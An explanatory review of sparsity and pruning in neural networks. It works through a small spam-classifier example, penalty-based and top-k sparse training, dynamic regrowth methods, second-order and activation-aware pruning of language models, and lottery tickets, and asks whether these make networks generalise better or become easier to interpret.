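# Sparsity and pruning in neural networks: effects on generalisation and interpretability

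## Connections, pruning and the question

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, and numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next. In an ordinary network, almost all of these numbers are nonzero, so nearly every neuron in one layer affects every neuron in the next. Engineers can make a network with far fewer connections by limiting how many it may have during training, or by training it in full and then deleting most of its connections, which is called pruning. The question is whether a network with few connections learns fewer and more general features of its data, and whether it is then more accurate on new data and easier for people to understand.

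Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* and traced the first work on pruning to the late 1980s and the 1990s. Researchers at that time pruned networks of tens to hundreds of weights, hoping to improve interpretability and accuracy on new data. Saving memory and computation later became the main motive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes. The survey found that pruning and related methods could shrink models 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. Hoefler and colleagues considered it an open question whether sparsity still makes a network easier to understand when it has millions or billions of weights.

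### How a small network computes and learns

A network that scores emails for spam can serve as an example. It has five inputs, each 1 or 0, which record whether the email contains a link, comes from an unknown sender, mentions money, is in capital letters, or has an attachment. Each of four neurons receives all five inputs, and one output unit receives the results from the four neurons. The four neurons form a *layer*, a group of units that compute side by side. A *weight*, or connection, is a number that multiplies a value passed from one unit to another, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection. This network has 20 weights into the neurons and 4 out of them, 24 in all.

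Suppose the first neuron has input weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.1. For an email that has a link and mentions money but has none of the other features, its weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result, 1.3, is the neuron's *activation*. If the other three neurons have activation zero on this email, and the weight from the first neuron to the output is 0.5, the network's score is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65.

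The email is spam, so the right score is 1. A *loss* measures the error; with squared error it is (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12. A *training step* computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the output weight, the gradient is 2 × (0.65 − 1) × 1.3 = −0.91. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.59, which alone raises the score to about 0.77. Training repeats such steps over many examples.

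Research on sparsity often uses three measures of a set of weights. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, L1 is the sum of their absolute values and L2 is the sum of their squares. For the five input weights of the first neuron, L0 is 4, L1 is 1.6 and L2 is 0.94. Adding L1 or L2 to the loss penalises large weights. This is one form of *regularisation*, which means any change to training that aims to improve performance on new data rather than on the training data.

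Much of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write each layer as two additions to that list:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

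The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block with a layer of neurons in the middle, much like the spam network, and it processes each token separately. *Attention* moves information between tokens. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of Python code, trained at OpenAI, in which one attention head carries the type of an opening quotation mark, single or double, forward to where the string has to close. *LayerNorm* rescales the numbers in the stream to a standard size before they enter each block. If a researcher removes many units, the stream shrinks, and LayerNorm has the unwanted side effect of amplifying whatever remains.

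### Generalisation and overfitting

*Generalisation* is a network's performance on data it was not trained on. Researchers measure it by setting some examples aside and testing the trained network on them. If every spam email in a small training set had an attachment, the spam network could reach a low loss by giving attachments a large weight, but it would then mark many legitimate emails as spam.

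The word *overfitting* has two meanings. *Deep learning* (2021), a review from the standpoint of statistics, distinguishes fitting the training data more closely than one should expect to from the poor predictions that are supposed to follow. Large networks often do the first without the second, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that this is not specific to neural networks by reproducing it in simple linear models, along with double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The claim that fewer weights mean less overfitting, and therefore better generalisation, thus needs evidence.

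### Features, circuits and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated the image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started.

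In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. This choice matters when asking whether sparse networks have "fewer features", because under that definition a count of the features in a small network is partly a claim about a larger network that nobody has trained.

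A *circuit* is a set of units (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that carries out one behaviour. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and Olah and colleagues could read its circuit from the weights. The neuron responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several different things. Another neuron in the same network, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to only one thing is *monosemantic*. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each may stand for any of 25 relations.

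In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This suggests a reason for the untidiness: sharing neurons between features means fewer are needed, and it works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The *superposition* hypothesis generalises from such cases, proposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons by having features share them.

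Elhage and colleagues built the smallest convincing example, a network that has to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features are usually present in the input, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the two directions further away. A ReLU can remove the negative readings, and the positive ones do little harm if the neighbours are rarely present at the same time. ("Sparse" in this work describes features that are rare in the data, and has nothing to do with how many weights are zero.)

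Elhage and colleagues conjectured from this that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and very sparse ones. If they are right, a network with many neurons and few connections might give each feature its own neuron, and this hope motivates much of the recent work on sparse weights. The hypothesis is still unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

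Researchers use *ablation* to find out what depends on a unit. They replace its activation with zero or with its average and see what changes. In the spam network, setting the first neuron to zero drops the score of the example email from 0.65 to 0. If the neuron's average over all emails is 0.4, mean ablation drops the score only to 0.2. The two methods can therefore give different estimates of how much a unit matters. Ablation also works on single connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions shifted.

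A circuit that still gives the right answers when everything around it is ablated may not compute them the way the full model does. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a circuit reflects what the full model computes, beyond giving the same answers. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a circuit that picks "he" or "she" to match a name. An attention head that concentrates on the name in the full model spreads its attention evenly over every token in the extracted circuit, which picks the right pronoun by other means.

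### Kinds of sparsity

A *dense* model is one in which almost all weights are nonzero. The *sparsity level* is the share of weights that are zero, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten is nonzero. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about one in a thousand is nonzero.

*Activation sparsity*, unlike weight sparsity, means that few neurons are active on any one input, regardless of how many weights are nonzero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and a rule that sets all but the eight largest activations to zero, without limiting the number of nonzero weights. The eight active neurons change from token to token, whereas a missing weight is absent for every input.

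Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, divide part of the network into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but Gao and colleagues class these models as dense in their weights because nearly all the weights inside the experts are nonzero. A model can also be sparse in both its weights and its activations. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models also mildly limit activations, leaving one in four nonzero.

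Models with few nonzero weights can be weight-sparse or pruned, and a finding about one kind need not hold for the other. A *weight-sparse* model trains under a limit on its nonzero weights, so it has to find a solution that fits the limit. A *pruned* model trains without a limit and loses weights or units later, so it keeps part of a dense solution, usually with some further training to repair the damage. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied pruned models, made by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from a dense image classifier that others had trained. Researchers also use "pruning" to mean stripping a finished model down to the circuit for a single task, as Gao and colleagues do with their weight-sparse models. This is a way of examining a model and does not change the model itself.

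### Fewer connections or fewer neurons

The spam network has 24 weights. Suppose a designer wants only 12. The designer could delete two of the four neurons, leaving a smaller dense network in which each neuron still has five input weights and one output weight. Or they could keep all four neurons and let each read only two inputs. If each neuron read only one input, 12 weights would be enough for six neurons.

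These networks are the same size by a count of weights and very different in what they can represent. The one with two neurons has to squeeze everything it knows about spam into two mixtures of all five inputs. In the network with four, a neuron can only be about a pair, such as "link and unknown sender", and a reader can describe it in a few words. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, cutting neurons should make it worse, while cutting connections and adding neurons should relieve it. A limit on connections is thus no guarantee of fewer features. It may leave room for more of them, each with fewer parts. (In the extreme the two limits do meet, since a neuron that loses all its input weights no longer responds to anything.)

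The difference shows up in accuracy too. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) trained versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They widened the network but kept the number of weights fixed by leaving out connections chosen at random before training.

| Width | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on new images |
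|---|---|---|
| 64, dense | 11.7 | 68.03% |
| 181, sparse | 11.7 | 70.66% |
| 181, dense | 90.7 | 70.91% |

Widening the network without adding weights produced about nine tenths of the gain from the wider dense network. The benefit has a limit, as the sparse network's result fell slightly, to 70.53%, at width 256. A sparse network may therefore beat a dense one with the same number of weights because it has more neurons, so a fair comparison has to state whether it held the number of weights or the number of neurons constant.

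### What counts as interpretable

There are several measures of "easier to understand", and they can disagree. Some apply to single neurons or weights. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most. The model then used only that description to sort 20 new texts by whether they activate the neuron, a task on which guessing scores 0.5. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use a similar test for individual weights, counting a weight as interpretable if a short rule predicts when it matters on new text.

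Gao and colleagues mainly measure circuit size, counted as the number of edges needed for each of 20 simple coding tasks. They also used a more demanding test of whether a person who has read the circuit can predict something new about the model. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages over the preceding text, so they expected long lists to dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model made these mistakes.

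Whether pruning appears to simplify a model's circuits can depend on how their size is measured. At 70% sparsity, the circuits in Zhang's pruned models have about a third as many weights as those in the dense model, but slightly more nodes. Pruning removed connections throughout the model, both inside and outside the circuits, and left a reader with at least as many parts to understand.

Researchers hold four broad positions on sparsity. One is that a network with few connections has little capacity to fit accidental details, so it has to rely on general patterns. Another is that pruning improves accuracy on new data because deleting weights disturbs training in a useful way, much as added noise does, and not because the network is smaller. The third, held by Gao and colleagues, is that models trained with sparse weights contain circuits simple enough for a person to understand completely.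 The fourth is that sparse weights are neither sufficient for understanding a network, as Zhang's pruned models suggest, nor necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found circuits of about a hundred neurons in ordinary dense language models.

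## Training a network under a limit on its connections

Researchers limit connections during training in two ways. One is to add a penalty for connections to the loss, so that training keeps a connection only if it lowers the error by more than the penalty. The other is to fix the number of connections and let training change where they are. The methods rank weights by size, or by how quickly changing them would lower the loss. Neither approach selects for general features or readable circuits, so any gain in generality or clarity is a by-product.

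### Penalties that shrink weights

Consider a single weight w, and suppose that the data alone would favour the value a. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

½(w − a)² + λ|w|

Let λ be 0.5 and a be 0.3 in the sum ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. The slope is (w − 0.3) + 0.5 for positive w, which is positive, and (w − 0.3) − 0.5 for negative w, which is negative. Moving w towards zero therefore lowers the sum from either side, and the minimum is at exactly zero. If a is 2, the minimum is at w = 1.5, where the slope is zero. The general solution is sign(a)·max(|a| − λ, 0), which statisticians call soft thresholding.

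An L2 penalty of ½λw² has slope λw, which approaches zero as w does. Close to zero, the penalty's slope is always smaller than the slope of the data loss, so the minimum is at w = a/(1 + λ), where a is the weight's best value without the penalty. L2 therefore shrinks every weight by the same proportion and removes none.

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for each nonzero weight. Keeping the larger weight at 2 adds 0.5, while removing it adds ½ × 2² = 2, so it stays at its full value. Removing the smaller weight adds only 0.045, so it is set to zero.

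| Value the data favour | With L2 | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |

L1 also shrinks every weight it keeps by λ, so raising λ to remove more connections weakens the remaining ones too. If the network then does better on new data, the cause could be fewer connections or smaller weights.

### Random gates

L0 avoids this problem, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The penalty is flat at every nonzero value and jumps at zero, so its slope doesn't show which weights to remove. Trying every combination is also impractical, because the 24 weights of the spam network allow about 16.8 million patterns of present and absent connections, and each further weight doubles the number.

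Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, multiplied each weight by a random gate z. If a gate were a coin toss that gave 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, the expected number of connections would be the sum of the π values, which has a usable gradient. The error on the data would still have none, because a toss gives 0 or 1 with nothing in between. They therefore replaced the toss with a smoother procedure, the *hard concrete* distribution:

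1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts log α for each gate, and β stays at 2/3.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is z.

When log α is 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and becomes a gate of exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 gives a gate of 1. Because u does not depend on log α, one can hold u fixed and calculate how the gate, and hence the error, changes with log α. The chance that the gate is nonzero also has a smooth formula, sigmoid(log α + 1.6), and the penalty is λ times the sum of these chances. Training lowers log α for weights that contribute little, and at −3 the gate is nonzero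 on only a fifth of draws. After training, the noise is dropped, and any gate whose log α is below about −2.4 is permanently 0.

Louizos and colleagues tested the method by training a wide image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They attached each gate to a whole group of weights, such as a neuron, so the method limited neurons more than connections. The error on new images was 21.18% without gates and 18.75% with them. Dropout, an older technique that switches off random neurons during training, gave 18.85%. Gates also switch units off at random, and their result is nearly the same as dropout's, so the smaller size of the network can explain little of the improvement.

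A designer cannot tell from the penalty strength λ how sparse the network will end up. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) makes the desired sparsity a constraint instead, and *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses a feedback controller to adjust the penalty strength during training.

### Simple and complex methods at scale

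Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran more than 4,000 experiments to compare such methods on larger tasks. They used ResNet-50, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and a transformer that translates English into German. One method was L0 gates, applied here to individual weights. Another, variational dropout, learns how much noise each weight tolerates and removes the weights that tolerate the most. The simplest, gradual magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero in stages over a single training run and lets them return if later steps enlarge them.

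On translation, the two complex methods were slightly ahead at low and middle sparsity, and magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity. On ResNet-50, across hundreds of runs, the gates either removed nothing or left a network that did no better than guessing. Gale and colleagues point to a mismatch between training and the finished model. With the constants above, a gate has to be zero on about 69% of training draws before it is fixed at zero in the finished model, so a network can train with many connections missing at any moment and still end up with all of them.

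Magnitude pruning reached 76.52% accuracy on ResNet-50 with 80% of the weights removed, compared with 76.69% for the dense network. This required some tuning, including keeping the first layer dense and training for 50% more steps. Gale and colleagues could not rule out that more complex pruning methods would do better under settings they had not tried, but later work has mostly continued to rank weights by size.

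### Keeping the largest weights

The most direct way to enforce a limit is to set all but the k largest weights to zero after each training step, an operation called *top-k*. With a limit of half the weights, applying top-k separately to each layer of the spam network would keep 10 of the 20 input weights and 2 of the 4 output weights.

Weight sizes are random at the start of training, so a strict limit would select connections mostly by chance. *Annealing* avoids this by starting with a dense network and lowering k gradually. If the spam network went steadily from 24 weights to 12 over the first half of training, it would have 18 weights a quarter of the way through training. Gao and colleagues train their weight-sparse transformers on such a schedule.

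Training needs a way to restore removed weights. Gao and colleagues compute gradients for all weights, including those at zero, so a weight returns if one update makes it large enough to enter the top k. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, instead store a full set of weights but run the network with only the largest, which they reselect at every step.

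Top-k selection can lock in the weights it chooses early, because those weights receive updates and grow while the rest stay too small to be selected. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Top-KAST*, updated the next-largest weights along with the active ones, and penalised the size of both groups so that unused weights could overtake them. They describe an early stage in which the selection keeps changing and a later one in which it settles and training only refines the weights' values. When they chose the extra weights at random rather than by size, accuracy was much better at 90% sparsity and much worse at higher levels.

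Annealing makes weight-sparse models harder to distinguish from pruned ones. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reserves the term dynamic sparse training for networks that start sparse and stay sparse, and contrasts them with networks that inherit their pattern of connections from a dense one. Gao and colleagues' models start dense, so by that standard they belong in the second group. Unlike models pruned after training, though, they spend a large part of training under the full limit.

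### Why a fixed pattern is hard to train

A designer could also choose the connections before training and never change them. Gale and colleagues tried this with patterns already known to work, those found by magnitude pruning. They reset the weights and trained again with the same connections. The new networks performed worse than the pruned ones, and the gap grew with sparsity. Neither restoring the original starting weights nor using fresh weights with twice as many training steps closed the gap.

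Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) investigated why networks that are sparse from the start train to worse solutions than pruned networks in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*. For ResNet-50, they found that the training loss fell all the way along a straight line from the sparse starting weights to the pruned network's weights. Ordinary training did not follow this path to the better solution.

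They then looked for a route from the poor solution that training had found to the good one. The straight line between them crossed a region of high loss, and so did the curves they fitted using only the permitted connections. When they let the curves also use the missing connections, they consistently found a route with much lower loss. This suggests that removing connections also removes ways out of a poor solution, although failing to find a route does not prove that none exists.

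Lack of capacity cannot explain why the retrained network did badly, because the pruned network had exactly the same connections and did well. Poor results from sparse training therefore do not always mean that the network has too few connections.

### Dropping and regrowing connections

If missing connections trap a network, it may help to change which ones are missing. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (2017) introduced sparse evolutionary training (SET), which starts from a random sparse pattern. After each pass through the training data, SET removes a fraction of the weights, those closest to zero, and adds the same number at random positions. In the networks tested, the connections became concentrated on a few neurons, which suggests that some neurons can remain complex even when the average number of connections is low.

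*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduces RigL, which replaces the random choice with a rule based on gradients. Even for a missing weight, one can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as the weight grew from zero. In the spam network, the first neuron has no connection to the "capital letters" input. For a spam email that has a link, mentions money and is in capitals, the network's score is 0.65, as before, and the neuron's output weight is 0.5, so the gradient for the missing weight is 2 × (0.65 − 1) × 0.5 × 1 = −0.35. The gradient is negative, so increasing the weight from zero would lower the loss.

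Every 100 steps, RigL removes the smallest weights in each layer (at first 30% of those present) and adds the same number of connections where the gradient is largest in absolute value. New weights start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's output. The share replaced declines over time, and replacement stops after about three quarters of training. *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a running average of gradients instead of the gradient at a single step, and also moved connections between layers.

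Evci and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-50, for which the dense network reached 76.8%:

| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random pattern | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller dense network of about the same size | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

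The result in the last row nearly matches the dense network's, but the dense network trained for only the normal number of steps. RigL also did worse than pruning on a model that predicts text character by character.

The fixed random pattern did worse than a small dense network, whereas Golubeva and colleagues found that a wide network with random missing connections beat a narrow dense one. This difference may be partly due to how the connections were divided among layers. When Evci and colleagues kept the smaller layers denser, accuracy with the fixed pattern rose from 70.6% to 72.1%, matching the small dense network. They also found a clear benefit from extra width when the connections could change during training. They made the MobileNet classifier about twice as wide and removed 75% of its weights, which left as many weights as in the standard version, and it scored 4.3 percentage points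 higher.

### Results on language models

These rankings did not hold for language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, trained models with 350 million weights on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. SET and RigL both did worse than a fixed pattern at every sparsity level.

| Sparsity level | Fixed pattern | RigL | SET | SET with warm-up | SET with warm-up and a higher learning rate |
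|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 25.75 | 24.71 | 22.52 | 21.61 |
| 70% | 23.55 | 27.83 | 26.38 | 24.08 | 22.93 |
| 80% | 25.40 | 28.85 | 27.87 | 25.59 | 23.93 |
| 90% | 27.44 | 29.90 | 28.96 | 27.67 | 25.85 |

Xiao and colleagues found that the loss jumped after each round of regrowth, and they traced the jumps to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam sets the size of each weight's steps from running averages of its past gradients. A regrown weight starts with no gradient history, so its first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate (the basic step size), while established weights usually move by less than the learning rate. The jumps did not occur when the researchers only removed weights, and they largely disappeared when regrown weights kept their old averages.

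Xiao and colleagues' remedy restarts Adam's step count for each new weight and raises that weight's learning rate gradually over ten steps. They also increase the overall learning rate as the network gets sparser. With both changes, SET beat the fixed pattern throughout. With the warm-up alone, it only roughly matched the fixed pattern. However, they adjusted the overall learning rate only for the methods that regrow connections. A fixed pattern might also have improved with a higher rate, so the advantage of moving connections is less certain than the last column suggests. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) has since adopted the warm-up for pruning large language models.

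Regrowth may not be necessary. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) removed weights gradually without restoring any and obtained strong results in the settings it tested.

Panferov and colleagues trained language models of 30 to 200 million weights with top-k selection to examine how sparsity affects loss. They found that a sparse model has the same loss as a dense model with fewer weights in total. Their formula multiplies the total number of weights by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the sparsity level, so a sparse model never improves on the dense model of the same width. But they used 100 tokens of text per weight, enough that overfitting was unlikely to matter, so their experiments would not have shown a benefit from preventing it.

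*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) studied active learning, a setting with little data in which a program repeatedly selects the examples that people should label next. RigL outperformed the dense network when there were many labelled examples. The paper attributes this to the method needing enough data to fit both the weights and the pattern of connections. If limiting connections helped mainly by preventing overfitting, its advantage should have been clearest when there were few labels.

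## Rules for removing weights from a trained network

Pruning starts from a network that already works, so one can delete a weight and measure how much the loss rises. Testing every weight this way in a language model with seven billion weights would take seven billion tests, and the results would not show the effect of removing many weights at once. Pruning rules estimate the rise in loss with less computation, and they differ mainly in which factors they ignore.

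### Estimating the cost of a removal

Suppose that each weight w_i changes by a small amount δ_i. The loss then changes by about

Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ H_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ H_ij δ_i δ_j

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here g_i is the gradient for weight i, and H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives. The entry H_ii measures how sharply the loss curves when weight i changes alone. The entry H_ij measures how far a change in weight j alters the effect of changing weight i. Removing weight i means choosing δ_i = −w_i.

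The simplest rule, *magnitude pruning*, removes the weights closest to zero. It correctly ranks weights by how much removing each one would raise the loss if the loss has the same curvature for every weight and the weights do not interact. It is popular partly because it needs no data.

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took account of the curvature for each weight. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradients are zero. They also ignored interactions between weights, because the Hessian of their network, with about 2,600 adjustable weights, already had 6.5 million entries. The estimated cost of removing a weight is then

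½ · H_ii · w_i²

Removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 10 raises the loss by an estimated 1.25, while removing a weight of 1 with curvature 1 raises it by an estimated 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, but Optimal Brain Damage would start with the larger one because removing it raises the loss less.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the rule on a network that reads handwritten digits. The loss rose much less than when they removed weights by magnitude. Their formula predicted the rise well until they had removed about 30% of the weights. Beyond that, it became inaccurate because it ignored interactions between weights and assumed small changes, while the weights being removed were large. With retraining, they could remove about 60% of the weights with almost no change in error on the training data or new data.

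### Correcting the weights that remain

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, asked how much the loss would rise if the other weights could adjust to make up for the missing one. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the interactions and finds the set of changes that raises the loss least, subject to weight i becoming zero. The cost and the changes are

cost = w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii)

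δ = −(w_i / [H⁻¹]_ii) × column i of H⁻¹

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

If two weights both equal 1 and the Hessian of the loss is H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Optimal Brain Damage estimates that removing the first weight raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the inverse of H, about [[5.26, −4.74], [−4.74, 5.26]], and estimates an increase of 1/(2 × 5.26) = 0.095. It also changes the second weight by −(1/5.26) × (−4.74) = 0.9, to 1.9.

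The 0.9 in the Hessian means that the two weights have nearly the same effect on the network's output, as they would if they were applied to two inputs that almost always occur together. Adjusting one weight can therefore make up for most of the effect of removing the other. If that entry were 0, both methods would give a loss increase of 0.5 and the second weight would stay at 1. A weight may thus have had a large effect on the output even if removing it raises the loss only slightly, and a connection that survives pruning may now have the effect that several connections used to produce together.

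Hassibi and Stork first tried Optimal Brain Surgeon on a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It removed the right weight every time, while the other two rules sometimes removed a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage.

They then used three small benchmarks whose answers follow logical rules. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 without changing their accuracy, and Hassibi and Stork argued that one could recover the rules from networks this small. On a larger task, learning to pronounce English text, they went from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and the error on new data fell by about a tenth. (Explanations for such gains come later.)

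### One layer at a time

The full Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the second-order idea practical by pruning each layer separately and replacing the model's loss with a local one. They ran 128 passages of web text through the model and recorded the inputs X that reached a layer with weights W. They then looked for sparse weights Ŵ that change the layer's output as little as possible, by minimising

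‖WX − ŴX‖²

For a single output of the layer, this error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for each removal. The Hessian is XXᵀ, up to a constant factor, and has only about 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

All outputs of a layer start with the same Hessian, but pruning removes different weights from each output, so each would need its own inverse Hessian. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and correcting only the weights that come later in that order, which lets every output use the same sequence of inverses. The corrections are less effective because they adjust fewer weights, but the method pruned a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

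OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.35 before pruning and 8.21 after SparseGPT removed half its weights. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised it to about 43,000. Smaller models did worse under SparseGPT. The perplexity of OPT-2.7B, for example, rose from 12.47 to 13.48. Frantar and Alistarh suggest that larger models are easier to prune because they have more weights than they need.

### Weights and their inputs

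Magnitude pruning had worked well on image classifiers, so its collapse on language models needs an explanation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point to a few values inside large language models that are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these values can have a large effect. Their rule, Wanda, scores each weight by

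|w_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the sample texts. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output and leaves the others unchanged.

Wanda's pruning rule is the diagonal rule of Optimal Brain Damage applied to SparseGPT's local error. For output i of a linear layer, the curvature for weight w_ij is proportional to ‖X_j‖², so removing that weight increases the error in proportion to w_ij²‖X_j‖². Wanda's score is the square root of this quantity, so it ranks the weights in the same order.

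The first neuron of the spam network shows how Wanda and magnitude pruning can remove different weights. Suppose the table gives the number of emails, in a sample of 100, in which each of the neuron's inputs is present. Each input is 1 or 0, so its norm is the square root of that number.

| Input | Weight | Emails with this input | Norm | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.5 | 36 | 6 | 3.0 |
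| Unknown sender | −0.2 | 81 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Mentions money | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Attachment | 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |

To remove two of these four weights, magnitude pruning would drop the attachment and unknown-sender weights, while Wanda would drop the attachment and money weights. Wanda drops the money weight, the largest of the four, because it affects only four emails. Wanda's choice changes the neuron's weighted sums less over the whole sample than magnitude pruning's, but changes them greatly for those four emails. The sample therefore partly determines which weights a pruned model keeps, and a weight that matters only for rare inputs is at risk of being removed.

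Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaMA models and measured average accuracy over seven tasks. For the 7-billion-weight model, accuracy was 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% before pruning. For the 65-billion-weight model, accuracy was 66.7% with Wanda, close to the 67.0% before pruning. SparseGPT's correction of the remaining weights seemed to add little on these tests.

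Updating the remaining weights matters more at higher sparsity. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares RIA, which does not update them, with ALPS, which does, on Llama 2 7B. At 50% sparsity, perplexity is 6.25 with RIA and 5.88 with ALPS. At 65%, it is 18.23 with RIA and 8.24 with ALPS.

### Lottery tickets

All these rules keep the trained values of the surviving weights, or adjust them. A different procedure keeps only the pattern of connections and returns the weights to their values from before training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used it to test whether a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone:

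1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, typically a fifth of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, and return to step 2.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" defines a *winning ticket* as a sparse network that trains to the dense network's accuracy in no more steps. In a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, some winning tickets had as few as 3.6% of the weights. The best ones learned faster than the dense network and were slightly more accurate on new images. With 21% of the weights left, for example, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the dense network.

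Frankle and Carbin then kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. The more connections these networks had lost, the more slowly they learned, and their accuracy fell below the dense network's when about 21% of the weights remained. The pattern of connections therefore could not explain the tickets' success without the original starting weights.

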